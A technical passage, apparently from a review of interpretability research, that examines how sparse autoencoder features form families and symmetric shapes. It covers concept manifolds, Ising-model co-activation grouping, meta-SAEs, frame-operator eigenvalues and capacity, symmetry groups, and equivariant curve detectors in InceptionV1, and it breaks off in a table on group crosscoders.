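Engels and colleagues argue that clustering should find such families because of the sparsity penalty. Two decoder vectors are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at almost every point. If many vectors are spread around the circle, each point needs only one or a few nearby vectors. A large dictionary should therefore learn many closely spaced vectors, and their high cosine similarities should place them in one cluster. In a synthetic test with two circles in perpendicular planes and an SAE of 64 features, clustering recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case, since each data point lay on only one circle and the number of clusters was given.

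Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, doubt that trained SAEs are so orderly. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a circle, along which the representations of one concept lie. They distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent one:

| | Features used for a circle | What fires at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | a small fixed group that spans its plane | the whole group |
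| Shattering | many, each covering its own arc | one or very few |
| Dilution | many, with heavily overlapping arcs | a changing, redundant group |

Shattering and dilution are forms of tiling, in which features cover a manifold piece by piece. The argument for clustering assumes something close to shattering. Under capture, the decoder vectors can be nearly perpendicular, in which case clustering them by cosine similarity fails. Bhalla and colleagues prove that, with an idealised encoder, capture occurs if a group of $k$ decoder vectors spans the manifold's subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and all cosines in the dictionary are smaller than $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, $k$ is 2, so the limit is $\tfrac13$, and a clustering threshold of 0.5 would never link the two vectors that represent it.

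To see which of these happens in practice, they built a benchmark of 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, disks and line segments, placed at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each synthetic activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to fire at once, and checked how well a few decoder vectors could reconstruct each shape. This worked best when about 4 features could fire. When fewer could fire, unrelated shapes shared features, and when many more could, the SAEs used redundant ones. A peak at 4 is a little odd, because it leaves one active feature per shape on average, and one feature cannot trace a circle. The shapes need 2.6 dimensions on average, so fully capturing four at once would take about ten active features.

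Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that varied one concept at a time, such as the day, the year, a colour or a temperature, and applied the same test to SAEs of five designs. Reconstruction kept improving long after the number of features had passed the number of dimensions the manifold needed, as dilution predicts. Some of the features for years fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. An analyst who looked at only one of these features would have trouble guessing that it belonged to a timeline.

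### Grouping features by when they fire

If the features of a family don't point in similar directions, it may still be possible to link them by when they fire. But simple co-activation counts can mislead, since two features can fire together only because both depend on a third. Suppose feature C fires on half of all inputs, and A and B each fire with probability 0.9 when C fires and 0.1 when it doesn't, independently of each other in both cases. A and B then fire together on 41% of inputs, compared with the 25% expected by chance, even though they have no direct connection.

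Bhalla and colleagues separate direct from indirect connections with the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if feature $i$ fires and $-1$ if it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how features $i$ and $j$ are related once the states of all the others are known. It is positive if they tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if neither helps to predict the other. In the example, C's couplings with A and B are both about 1.1, and the coupling between A and B is zero.

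They fit these numbers by predicting each feature's state from the states of the others, which requires data and not just the weights. They then group features with strong couplings of either sign. Negative couplings matter because features for Monday and Thursday can belong to the same family even if they never fire on the same token. In principle, the signs also distinguish the three regimes. Mostly positive couplings within a group suggest capture, mostly negative ones suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution.

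Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four other measures: decoder cosine, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, the correlation between firing strengths, and pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of the ratio of observed to chance co-activation). They took the three most relevant features from each of three families (colours, days and temperatures) and checked whether similarity was high within families and low between them. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability separated the families most clearly, while decoder cosine and the correlation failed to separate them. They conclude that features belong to a family because they fire together, not because their decoder vectors point in similar directions.

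That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine features. Families are also harder to find by cosine among so few features than in a whole dictionary. In the evenly spaced week above, Monday, Wednesday and Friday have pairwise cosines of −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90, so on their own they do not look like a family. They end up in one cluster only because the other four days link them. Bhalla and colleagues may also have chosen the nine features in a way that lowers cosines within a family. Elsewhere in the study, they select features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over, which favours vectors that point in different directions.

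So the two studies are largely compatible. Engels and colleagues showed that decoder cosines can find a family, while Bhalla and colleagues gave good theoretical reasons, and some evidence, to expect that they will often miss one. Neither study measured what fraction of a language model's families each method recovers. Applied to a full dictionary of 32,768 features, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain measurements are in scientific text. The weekdays are not among the examples shown, and Bhalla and colleagues themselves call such grouping an unreliable workaround.

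Decoder vectors become more useful once the group is known. Bhalla and colleagues projected activations onto the subspace spanned by a family's three decoder vectors, and this showed the arrangement of days and colours more clearly than plotting how strongly the features fired.

### Looking for shared subspaces

Another way around the problem of perpendicular vectors is to group decoder vectors that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, whatever the angles between them. A group must have more vectors than the subspace has dimensions, since any two vectors lie in a common plane. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this idea to 16,384 decoder vectors from Gemma 2 9B to look for families arranged as a triangle or tetrahedron, whose corners stand for distinct possibilities and whose interior stands for mixtures of them. One candidate seemed to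 have first, second and third person at its corners.

Levinson grouped the features without data, but then fitted shapes to activations and kept 13 candidates. The main test was whether an activation's position within the shape predicted the scores of next tokens better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 passed, either near the corners or in the interior. Only three random groups got through the same screening, and none of them passed the test. That comparison is weak, because even if random groups passed as often as the real candidates, all three would fail 23% of the time. Steering the model towards a corner worked about as well for the random groups as for most of the real ones. Subspace clustering can therefore propose families from decoder vectors alone, but most of its proposals here failed when checked against data.

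### Analogies and topics

Pairs of features can also share a relation. In the classic example from word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four vectors form a parallelogram. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such shapes among Gemma 2's decoder vectors by clustering the differences between pairs, but found mostly noise.

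To find out why, Li and colleagues examined activations for word pairs with known relations, and found that word length was obscuring meaning in the earliest layer. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the step from a country to its capital adds 1 along one axis, and each letter of length adds 0.2 along another. Austria to Vienna is then $(1, -0.2)$ and Switzerland to Bern is $(1, -1.4)$, with a cosine of only 0.73. Ignoring the length axis makes the two steps identical. When they removed distracting directions like this with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups, much clearer parallelograms appeared. But they used activations and a list of relations known in advance, so the result shows why a search of decoder vectors might fail, but not that decoder vectors form such parallelograms.

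They had more success at a coarser scale. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, counted which features fired within the same block of 256 tokens, and clustered the features by these counts. The clusters corresponded to broad kinds of text: code and mathematics, short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. Clustering the decoder vectors by cosine similarity gave groups that agreed with these clusters 954 standard deviations better than chance. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's cluster from its decoder vector, 74 standard deviations better than from random vectors.

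These numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how close the agreement is, since even a weak relation is easy to detect with 16,000 features. The result is also compatible with the finding that close neighbours in a dictionary rarely fire on the same token, because two features can respond to different words in the same kind of document. So decoder vectors give some indication of a feature's general topic, which is much less specific than membership in a family like the weekdays.

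### Features that belong to several families

Clustering puts each feature in exactly one group, so it poorly suits features that combine several concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set, although it contains no new information.

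Suppose the six basic directions are perpendicular, and each combined vector is the sum of its colour and its shape, rescaled to length one. "Blue square" then has a cosine of 0.5 with "blue circle" and with "red square", and 0 with "red circle". A threshold below 0.5 merges all nine vectors into one cluster, and a threshold above it leaves all nine separate. No threshold recovers both the blue family and the square family, because "blue square" belongs to both.

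Leask and colleagues dealt with this by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It approximates each decoder vector as a sparse sum of more basic directions, so one feature can belong to several families. They applied it to 49,152 decoder vectors from GPT-2, with a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, about 4 of which were active for each vector. The meta-SAE split the vector for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

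The decomposition needs no data beyond what was used to train the original SAE, but naming the parts requires texts on which the original features fire. To test the decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to choose the matching feature from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but the four wrong options were picked at random and so were probably easy to rule out.

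The meta-features also resembled the features of a smaller SAE trained directly on the model's activations. Replacing the meta-features with the smaller SAE's vectors made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that they do more than compress the dictionary. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so its decompositions miss nearly half of what distinguishes one feature from another. They also show what the vectors are made of rather than how they are arranged, so a meta-SAE might reveal that seven features share a weekday component without revealing that the days form a circle.

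### A ring or seven spokes?

Even when a family forms a circle, the points between its members may have no meaning. Engels and colleagues suggested that Mistral's weekday circle is continuous, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, accept the circular arrangement but dispute this interpretation. Their evidence comes from activations, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and examined the points between them.

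Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the curve at an early layer and measured the effect near the output. The effect changed little near each day and rapidly in between. When they extended the measurement inside and outside the curve, the regions where the effect changed little formed seven spokes. Part of this pattern comes from the model's scores for weekday names, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those scores.

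They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- Clock times shifted the representation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by about a minute, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
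- Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the representation inwards along one day's spoke and not across to the other day.
- In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered at first. Most of the scatter disappeared after Gupta and colleagues swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average for each context, leaving seven separate clusters.

This is strong evidence against a continuous scale of time between weekdays. But if the weekdays are seven separate points on a circle, they strictly count as a reducible family, because a straight line through any two of the points splits off a simpler part that never occurs together with the rest. Engels and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring how reducible a family is instead of applying the strict definition.

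The decoder vectors alone could not have shown whether the weekdays form seven isolated clusters or a continuous ring, because an SAE could learn seven vectors around a circle from either, dividing the ring into seven arcs. Other families may differ from the weekdays. Engels and colleagues found that "winter" fell between December and January in Mistral's circle of months, so at least one point in a gap between months is meaningful. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, which have seven distinct values to begin with, and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

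## How can a weight matrix show that features are arranged symmetrically?

A set of feature vectors is symmetric when some rotation or reflection of the space rearranges the vectors but leaves the set unchanged. For example, if the vectors for the seven weekdays were evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the circle by one seventh of a turn would move each day to the next. An analyst who knows which features form the set can check this from the stored vectors. In a whole dictionary, however, these sets are unknown, and the order of the features in the matrix doesn't show which ones belong together. Ivanov and colleagues try to overcome this problem using the eigenvalues of the frame operator.

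### Groups and orbits

The symmetries of a set of vectors form a group. This means that leaving everything in place counts as a symmetry, that every symmetry has another one that undoes it, and that one symmetry followed by another is again a symmetry. The two games in Ivanov and colleagues' example give five features in three dimensions:

$$\text{rock} = (1,0,0), \quad \text{paper} = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0\right), \quad \text{scissors} = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0\right),$$

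$$\text{heads} = (0,0,1), \quad \text{tails} = (0,0,-1).$$

The triangle lies in the horizontal plane and has six symmetries. The pair lies on the vertical axis and has two, since heads and tails can stay or swap. Any of the six can be combined with either of the two, so the whole group has 12 symmetries.

No symmetry maps rock to heads, so the features of each game form one orbit, a set of features that the group can map to one another. Finding the orbits would therefore sort the features into families without running the model.

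### A matrix that ignores the numbering

If the features are listed game by game, their Gram matrix has one block per game and zeros elsewhere. If they are listed as rock, heads, paper, tails, scissors, the same features give

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & 1 & 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

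With five features, one can still recover the blocks by following the non-zero entries. In a trained dictionary, almost every entry is non-zero, and a useful order is much harder to find.

The frame operator adds the features up instead:

$$F = \sum_i w_i w_i^\top = WW^\top.$$

Each term $w_i w_i^\top$ is a table of the products of one feature's coordinates, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In the games example, the first diagonal entry is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac32$, the second is $\tfrac34 + \tfrac34 = \tfrac32$, and the third is $1 + 1 = 2$. The other entries cancel, which leaves

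$$F = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac32 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top F u$ is the sum of the squared inner products of $u$ with all the features, so it measures how much the features lie along $u$. It equals 2 for the vertical axis and $\tfrac32$ for every horizontal direction.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. All the vectors with the same eigenvalue make up an eigenspace. Here $F$ has two eigenspaces: the horizontal plane, with eigenvalue $\tfrac32$, and the vertical axis, with eigenvalue 2. These are the subspaces that the two games occupy.

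The Gram matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues. If $Gx = \lambda x$, then

$$F(Wx) = WW^\top W x = W(Gx) = \lambda\,(Wx),$$

so $W$ turns each eigenvector of $G$ with a non-zero eigenvalue into an eigenvector of $F$, and $W^\top$ does the reverse. With the features listed game by game, for example, $x = (2,-1,-1,0,0)$ satisfies $Gx = \tfrac32 x$, and $Wx$ is $(3,0,0)$, which lies in the horizontal plane. The Gram matrix is larger, so it has two further eigenvalues. Both are zero, because the vectors of each game add up to zero.

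Rotating the whole space changes the entries of $F$ but not those of $G$, while renumbering the features changes the entries of $G$ but not those of $F$. Neither operation changes the non-zero eigenvalues of either matrix.

### How much of a dimension does each feature get?

Five features share three dimensions here, and Elhage and colleagues introduced a measure of how much each one gets. They call it fractional dimensionality:

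$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}.$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$. Rock's share is $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and heads's share is $1/(1+1) = \tfrac12$. The five shares add up to $3 \times \tfrac23 + 2 \times \tfrac12 = 3$, the number of dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) call the same quantity capacity and prove that the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

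The spectral measure describes where a feature's share comes from. To compute it, Ivanov and colleagues split each feature into its parts in the eigenspaces of $F$ and record the fraction $p_{ik}$ of its squared length that falls in eigenspace $k$. These fractions add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the eigenvalues, and

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_k p_{ik}\lambda_k}.$$

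The denominator is the average crowding of the directions that the feature uses. The measure for rock is concentrated entirely on the eigenvalue $\tfrac32$, and the measure for heads entirely on 2. Features like these, which lie in a single eigenspace, are called localised.

Two unit vectors 60 degrees apart in a plane are not localised. Their frame operator has eigenvalue $\tfrac32$ along the line midway between them and $\tfrac12$ at right angles to it. Each vector has three quarters of its squared length along the first direction and one quarter along the second. The average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares, is $\tfrac54$, so each vector gets the reciprocal, $\tfrac45$ of a dimension, and together they use 1.6 of the 2 available.

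### Full capacity forces every feature into one eigenspace

The localisation theorem says that this waste is unavoidable for features that are not localised. If the values of $D_i$ add up to the number of dimensions $m$, then every feature lies in a single eigenspace of $F$. The proof compares $D_i$ with another quantity, the leverage of the feature:

$$\ell_i = w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 \sum_k \frac{p_{ik}}{\lambda_k}.$$

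1. The leverages always add up to $m$, however the features are arranged, because their sum is the trace of $F^{-1}F$.
2. $D_i$ is never larger than $\ell_i$. The average of a set of positive numbers, multiplied by the average of their reciprocals, is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the numbers are the same.
3. If the $D_i$ also add up to $m$, none of them can fall short of its leverage. Each feature's spectral measure must then sit on a single eigenvalue.

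For the two vectors 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues average $\tfrac54$ and their reciprocals average 1, so each vector has a $D_i$ of $\tfrac45$ but a leverage of 1.

Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so at full capacity the features split into groups that do not interfere with one another. Within a group that spans the subspace $V$, the features satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in \text{group}} w_i w_i^\top = \lambda I \quad \text{on } V.$$

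A set of vectors with this property is a tight frame, which means every direction in the subspace is equally crowded. If $p$ unit vectors form a tight frame in $d$ dimensions, then $\lambda = p/d$ and each vector gets $d/p$ of a dimension.

Scherlis and colleagues had proved essentially the same result in 2022. They showed that a matrix uses its full capacity exactly when its features split into perpendicular blocks and are evenly spread within each. The spectral measure adds a way to find the individual features that depart from this pattern. They also note that whether a matrix uses its full capacity depends on how capacity is defined. Under an alternative definition they consider, which amounts to the leverage $\ell_i$, any set of features that spans the space uses the full capacity, so full capacity would imply nothing about how the features are arranged.

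### Do trained toy models fill their capacity?

The values of $d/p$ explain a striking pattern that Elhage and colleagues had found in toy models. They trained models to store up to 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. The values of $D_i$ gathered at a few particular fractions:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Eigenvalue | Share of a dimension |
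|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 8/3 | 3/8 |

Five charges that repel one another on a sphere settle into the same shape as in the games example, with three on the equator and one at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found that features in this shape get $\tfrac23$ or $\tfrac12$ of a dimension, as the split into a triangle and a pair predicts, rather than the $\tfrac35$ each would get if all five had equal shares.

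To test the premise of full capacity, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each. They varied the hidden layer from 16 to 512 dimensions and the probability that a feature was absent from 0 to 99%, with two random seeds for each setting. In every run, the shares added up to about the number of dimensions, falling slightly short when features were rare.

They then grouped the features by eigenspace and checked whether $D_i$ was proportional to squared length with slope $1/\lambda$, as localisation implies. Across about 3.3 million features, the fit was best for features that were often present, and rarer features were more spread out over the eigenvalues. This is a problem for the theory because superposition matters most when features are rare.

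Features can also use nearly all of the capacity while being far from strictly localised. Suppose rock's vector is 10% longer than the others. The triangle's eigenvalues become 1.71 and 1.5, and paper now has a quarter of its squared length on the first and three quarters on the second. The three features still use 1.996 of their 2 dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such cases. If at least 99% of the capacity is in use, features whose $D_i$ is 10% or more below their leverage can account for at most a tenth of the total leverage. But a feature that spreads over many nearly equal eigenvalues loses almost no capacity, so nearly full capacity does not show that the feature belongs to any particular group.

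Researchers only partly understand why training should fill the capacity. In a toy network with squared activations, Scherlis and colleagues showed that giving any one feature more capacity always lowers the loss, so the best solution uses all the available capacity. Ivanov and colleagues showed that the symmetric tight frames are fixed points of training if all features are equally rare. This means training would stop at such a frame if it got there, but it doesn't show that training gets there or returns after a small disturbance.

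### What the eigenvalues leave undecided

The frame operator separates the games because a triangle and a pair have different numbers of features per dimension. It can't separate two triangles in perpendicular planes, because it equals $\tfrac32 I$ in their four dimensions and all six features share one eigenspace. The same happens in a model that stores 60 features as 30 opposed pairs in 30 dimensions. Its frame operator is $2I$, which shows that there are two features per dimension but not which ones are paired. In both cases, the Gram matrix still shows which features belong together, because features from different triangles or pairs have an inner product of zero.

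Different shapes can also have the same frame operator. The eight corners of a cube, scaled to length one, give $\tfrac83 I$, and so do the same corners after one face has turned by 45 degrees to make a square antiprism. Both shapes give each feature $\tfrac38$ of a dimension. Their inner products differ:

| | Inner products of one corner with the other seven | Sum of their squares |
|---|---|---|
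| Cube | 1/3 (three times), −1/3 (three times), −1 | 5/3 |
| Twisted cube | 1/3 (twice), −1/3, 0.14 (twice), −0.80 (twice) | 5/3 |

The frame operator fixes the sum of the squares but not the individual values.

It also doesn't depend on signs, since $(-w)(-w)^\top = ww^\top$. If tails pointed the same way as heads, $F$ would still have the diagonal $\tfrac32, \tfrac32, 2$, and each would still get half a dimension. But the network could no longer distinguish them, whereas a ReLU can separate features that point in opposite directions. Ivanov and colleagues state that $d+1$ features forming a tight frame in $d$ dimensions must form a simplex, the general name for shapes such as the triangle and the tetrahedron. For unit vectors, this is true only up to sign. Reversing one of the triangle's vectors leaves a tight frame, but the three vectors no longer add up to zero.

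A tight frame need not be symmetric. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any shares between 0 and 1 are possible, as long as they add up to the number of dimensions. For example, three features can fill a plane with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A symmetry can only move a feature to one with an equal share, so no symmetry moves any of these three to another. In Scherlis and colleagues' network with squared activations, all the features that shared dimensions belonged to one large, irregular block of this kind.

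A symmetric family of features need not be localised either. For example, seven weekday vectors could be evenly spaced around a circle, each with a shared "weekday" component as long as the circle's radius, and then scaled to length one. A rotation takes each day to the next, so all seven form one orbit. Their frame operator has eigenvalue $\tfrac74$ in the plane of the circle and $\tfrac72$ along the shared direction. Every day has half its squared length in each of these eigenspaces, so none is localised, and the seven days use only $\tfrac83$ of their 3 dimensions. A search restricted to localised features would therefore miss them despite their symmetry.

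### From inner products to a symmetry group

To identify the shape of a group of features, Ivanov and colleagues go back to its Gram matrix and compare it with known patterns called association schemes. An association scheme sorts all pairs of features into classes according to how the two are related. The pairs of a pentagon's corners, for example, fall into three classes:

| Class | Inner product | Corners next to both |
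|---|---|---|
| A corner with itself | 1 | 2 |
| Neighbours | 0.31 | 0 |
| Non-neighbours | −0.81 | 1 |

The classes form an association scheme because counts like those in the last column are the same for every pair in a class. Each class is the orbit of one pair of corners under the symmetries. Symmetries preserve inner products, so all pairs in a class have the same inner product.

Every association scheme also splits the space with one coordinate per feature into fixed perpendicular subspaces. Ivanov and colleagues prove that a group of features fits a scheme exactly when its Gram matrix rescales each of these subspaces by a single number. For the pentagon, the subspaces have 1, 2 and 2 dimensions, and the Gram matrix rescales them by $0$, $\tfrac52$ and $0$ respectively. To apply this result, the analyst has to propose a scheme and decide which feature goes at which corner, which brings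 back the numbering problem. Five features can go around a pentagon in only 12 ways, but the number grows very quickly for larger shapes.

Computational geometry has a more general method. Bremner, Dutour Sikirić and colleagues (2012), in *Computing symmetry groups of polyhedra*, build the frame operator and use it to fill a table with the entries

$$t_{ij} = w_i^\top F^{-1} w_j.$$

The symmetries can be found by drawing a network with one point per vector, colouring the line between points $i$ and $j$ according to $t_{ij}$, and using standard software to find every renumbering of the points that preserves all the colours. In the version in *Affine Symmetries of Orbit Polytopes* (2014), each point also has a colour, given by $t_{ii}$, the feature's leverage. For the games, the entries are $\tfrac23$ and $-\tfrac13$ within the triangle, $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ within the pair, and 0 between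 them. Exactly 12 renumberings preserve this table, and they are the 12 symmetries.

Multiplying all the features by an invertible matrix does not change $t_{ij}$. For example, stretching the triangle horizontally changes its angles, but the table still has all six symmetries. This invariance is useful when the scale of each direction is arbitrary, as with the word embeddings that Elhage and colleagues discuss. But it also means that any three vectors that span a plane and add up to zero count as fully symmetric, whatever the angles between them. An analyst who cares about angles can colour the lines by the entries of the Gram matrix instead.

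*Affine Symmetries of Orbit Polytopes* also proves that if a shape's symmetries can take any pair of its corners to any other pair, the shape is a simplex. Rock, paper and scissors meet this condition, but a circle of weekdays does not, because Monday and Tuesday are closer together than Monday and Thursday.

The main obstacle with trained weights is that no two entries are exactly equal, so an exact search would find no symmetry except the one that leaves everything in place. Bremner and colleagues have a milder version of this problem because of rounding errors. They treat values within a chosen tolerance as equal, check whether each renumbering corresponds to a matrix, and reduce the tolerance if it doesn't. Training error is much larger than rounding error, and there may be no natural tolerance. If 0.30 counts as equal to 0.32, and 0.32 to 0.34, the analyst has to decide whether 0.30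 equals 0.34. The method also handles only a few thousand vectors, fewer than most SAEs contain, so it suits candidate families of features better than whole dictionaries.

### Would a random dictionary look the same?

Nearly full capacity would be good evidence of structure if unstructured features left much of it unused, but large random dictionaries do not. The squared inner product of two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions averages exactly $1/m$. With $n$ such vectors, each therefore gets about $m/(m+n-1)$ of a dimension, and together they use a fraction of about $n/(m+n-1)$ of the capacity:

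| | Features | Dimensions | Capacity used by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues' largest hidden layer | 1,024 | 512 | 67% |
| Ivanov and colleagues' smallest hidden layer | 1,024 | 16 | 99% |
| Dictionary the size of Li and colleagues' SAE for Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 2,304 | 88% |
| Dictionary the size of Engels and colleagues' SAE for Mistral 7B | 65,536 | 4,096 | 94% |

In the toy models with 512 dimensions, full capacity is thus a result of training, but with 16 dimensions it is almost no evidence of what training did. The eigenvalues of a random dictionary also get closer together, relative to their average, as the number of features per dimension grows. With 16 features per dimension they range from about 9 to 25, around an average of 16, and with 100 they range from about 81 to 121, around an average of 100.

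The same caution applies to statistics on overlaps between features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports that squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the dimension, and that four families of open language models match its toy model's predictions. Random vectors follow the same rule, so the match supports superposition but not any particular arrangement. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) challenged a study of concept geometry by showing that randomness could produce similar results.

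Any claim of symmetry needs a comparison with random vectors to show whether the inner products within a group repeat more often than they would by chance. Ideally, the random vectors should have the same lengths and the same frame operator as the real features. Inner products between random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions form a bell curve around zero with a typical size of 0.016, whereas those between the five unit vectors of a regular pentagon take only two values, 0.31 and −0.81.

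### From toy models to language models

Ivanov and colleagues did not measure localisation in any real language model, and they confirmed full capacity only in toy models. As indirect evidence, they note that the weight matrices of well-trained networks tend to have a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones. In the physics of disordered materials, similar eigenvalue distributions accompany a form of localisation. This is only an analogy, because a list of eigenvalues does not show how any feature is spread over them.

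Evidence from real dictionaries suggests that the theorem will not apply directly. Li and colleagues found that the decoder vectors in Gemma 2 are spread very unevenly. Unlike in a random dictionary, the eigenvalues of the cloud of vectors, which describe how much the vectors vary in each direction, follow a power law that is steepest in the middle layers. If the frame operator's eigenvalues are all different, each eigenspace is a single line, and a localised feature could share its eigenspace only with copies or opposites of itself. Triangles and pentagons would appear only if the analyst treated nearby eigenvalues as equal, and a smooth power law gives no obvious threshold for grouping them.

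Real features also differ in how often they occur and which others they occur with, whereas the regular shapes come from toy models whose features are independent and interchangeable. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, the model dropped it and the other four formed two opposed pairs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that a model can arrange correlated features so that overlaps between those that fire together are helpful, which produces clusters and cycles that the standard account of superposition does not explain.

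The method is more promising for a small set of features that clustering has already picked out. If the days were evenly spaced, the frame operator of the seven weekday vectors alone would have two equal eigenvalues, whether or not the vectors shared a common component. Seven unrelated vectors would rarely produce equal eigenvalues. The analyst would still need the inner products to find the order of the days.

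## Do trained networks contain symmetric families of features, and why?

Some of the clearest symmetric families in a trained network come from InceptionV1, a vision model that labels photographs. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes ten of the model's neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation. Rotating the image shifts the response from one detector to the next. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. This design ensures that the model treats a curve the same way wherever it appears, but doesn't require matching detectors for different orientations.

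A network $f$ is equivariant if $f(gx) = g\,f(x)$, meaning that transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the network's response. For the curve detectors, the $g$ on the left rotates the image by about 36 degrees, and the $g$ on the right moves each detector's activation to the next detector. The ten detectors form one orbit under these rotations.

In other families, the features differ in hue or size, or are mirror images of each other. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, while mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, are more common in the middle layers. The training images may explain this. Short edges can point in any direction. Dogs rarely appear upside down in photographs, but they probably face left about as often as right.

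The symmetry also appears in the weights between families. Take four early curve detectors a quarter turn apart and the four matching detectors in a later layer. Each later detector receives positive weights from the early detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the opposite one. If the weights depend only on relative orientation, four numbers fill the whole table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & r & -q & s \\ s & p & r & -q \\ -q & s & p & r \\ r & -q & s & p \end{pmatrix}$$

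The matrix is circulant, meaning each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. In InceptionV1, each entry is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position in the image, and the grid rotates along with the detectors.

An analyst can check this pattern without running images through the network, but must first work out which neurons belong to the family and in what order. Olah and colleagues found the families by hand, and they chose these four detectors because their weights were unusually clean. They warn that some families have missing members and that the symmetry is only approximate.

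### Training a dictionary on rotated images

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search for families. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors from one set of features. Gorton's version reconstructs the activations for every transformed copy of an image. If $h(I)$ is the activation vector for image $I$, it computes

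$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h(I) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad h(gI) \approx W_g\,z + b_g \quad \text{for every } g.$$

Gorton used 16 rotations, each with and without a flip, so every feature has one encoder vector and 32 decoder vectors. The encoder receives only the original image, so each feature has to predict the network's responses to the other 31 versions.

A toy case with four rotations shows why this helps. Suppose that neurons $n_1$ to $n_4$ detect curves facing up, right, down and left, and that $m_1$ and $m_2$ detect horizontal and vertical lines. The decoder vectors then point along these neurons:

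| Feature | Original | Turned 90° | Turned 180° | Turned 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve facing up | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | $n_4$ |
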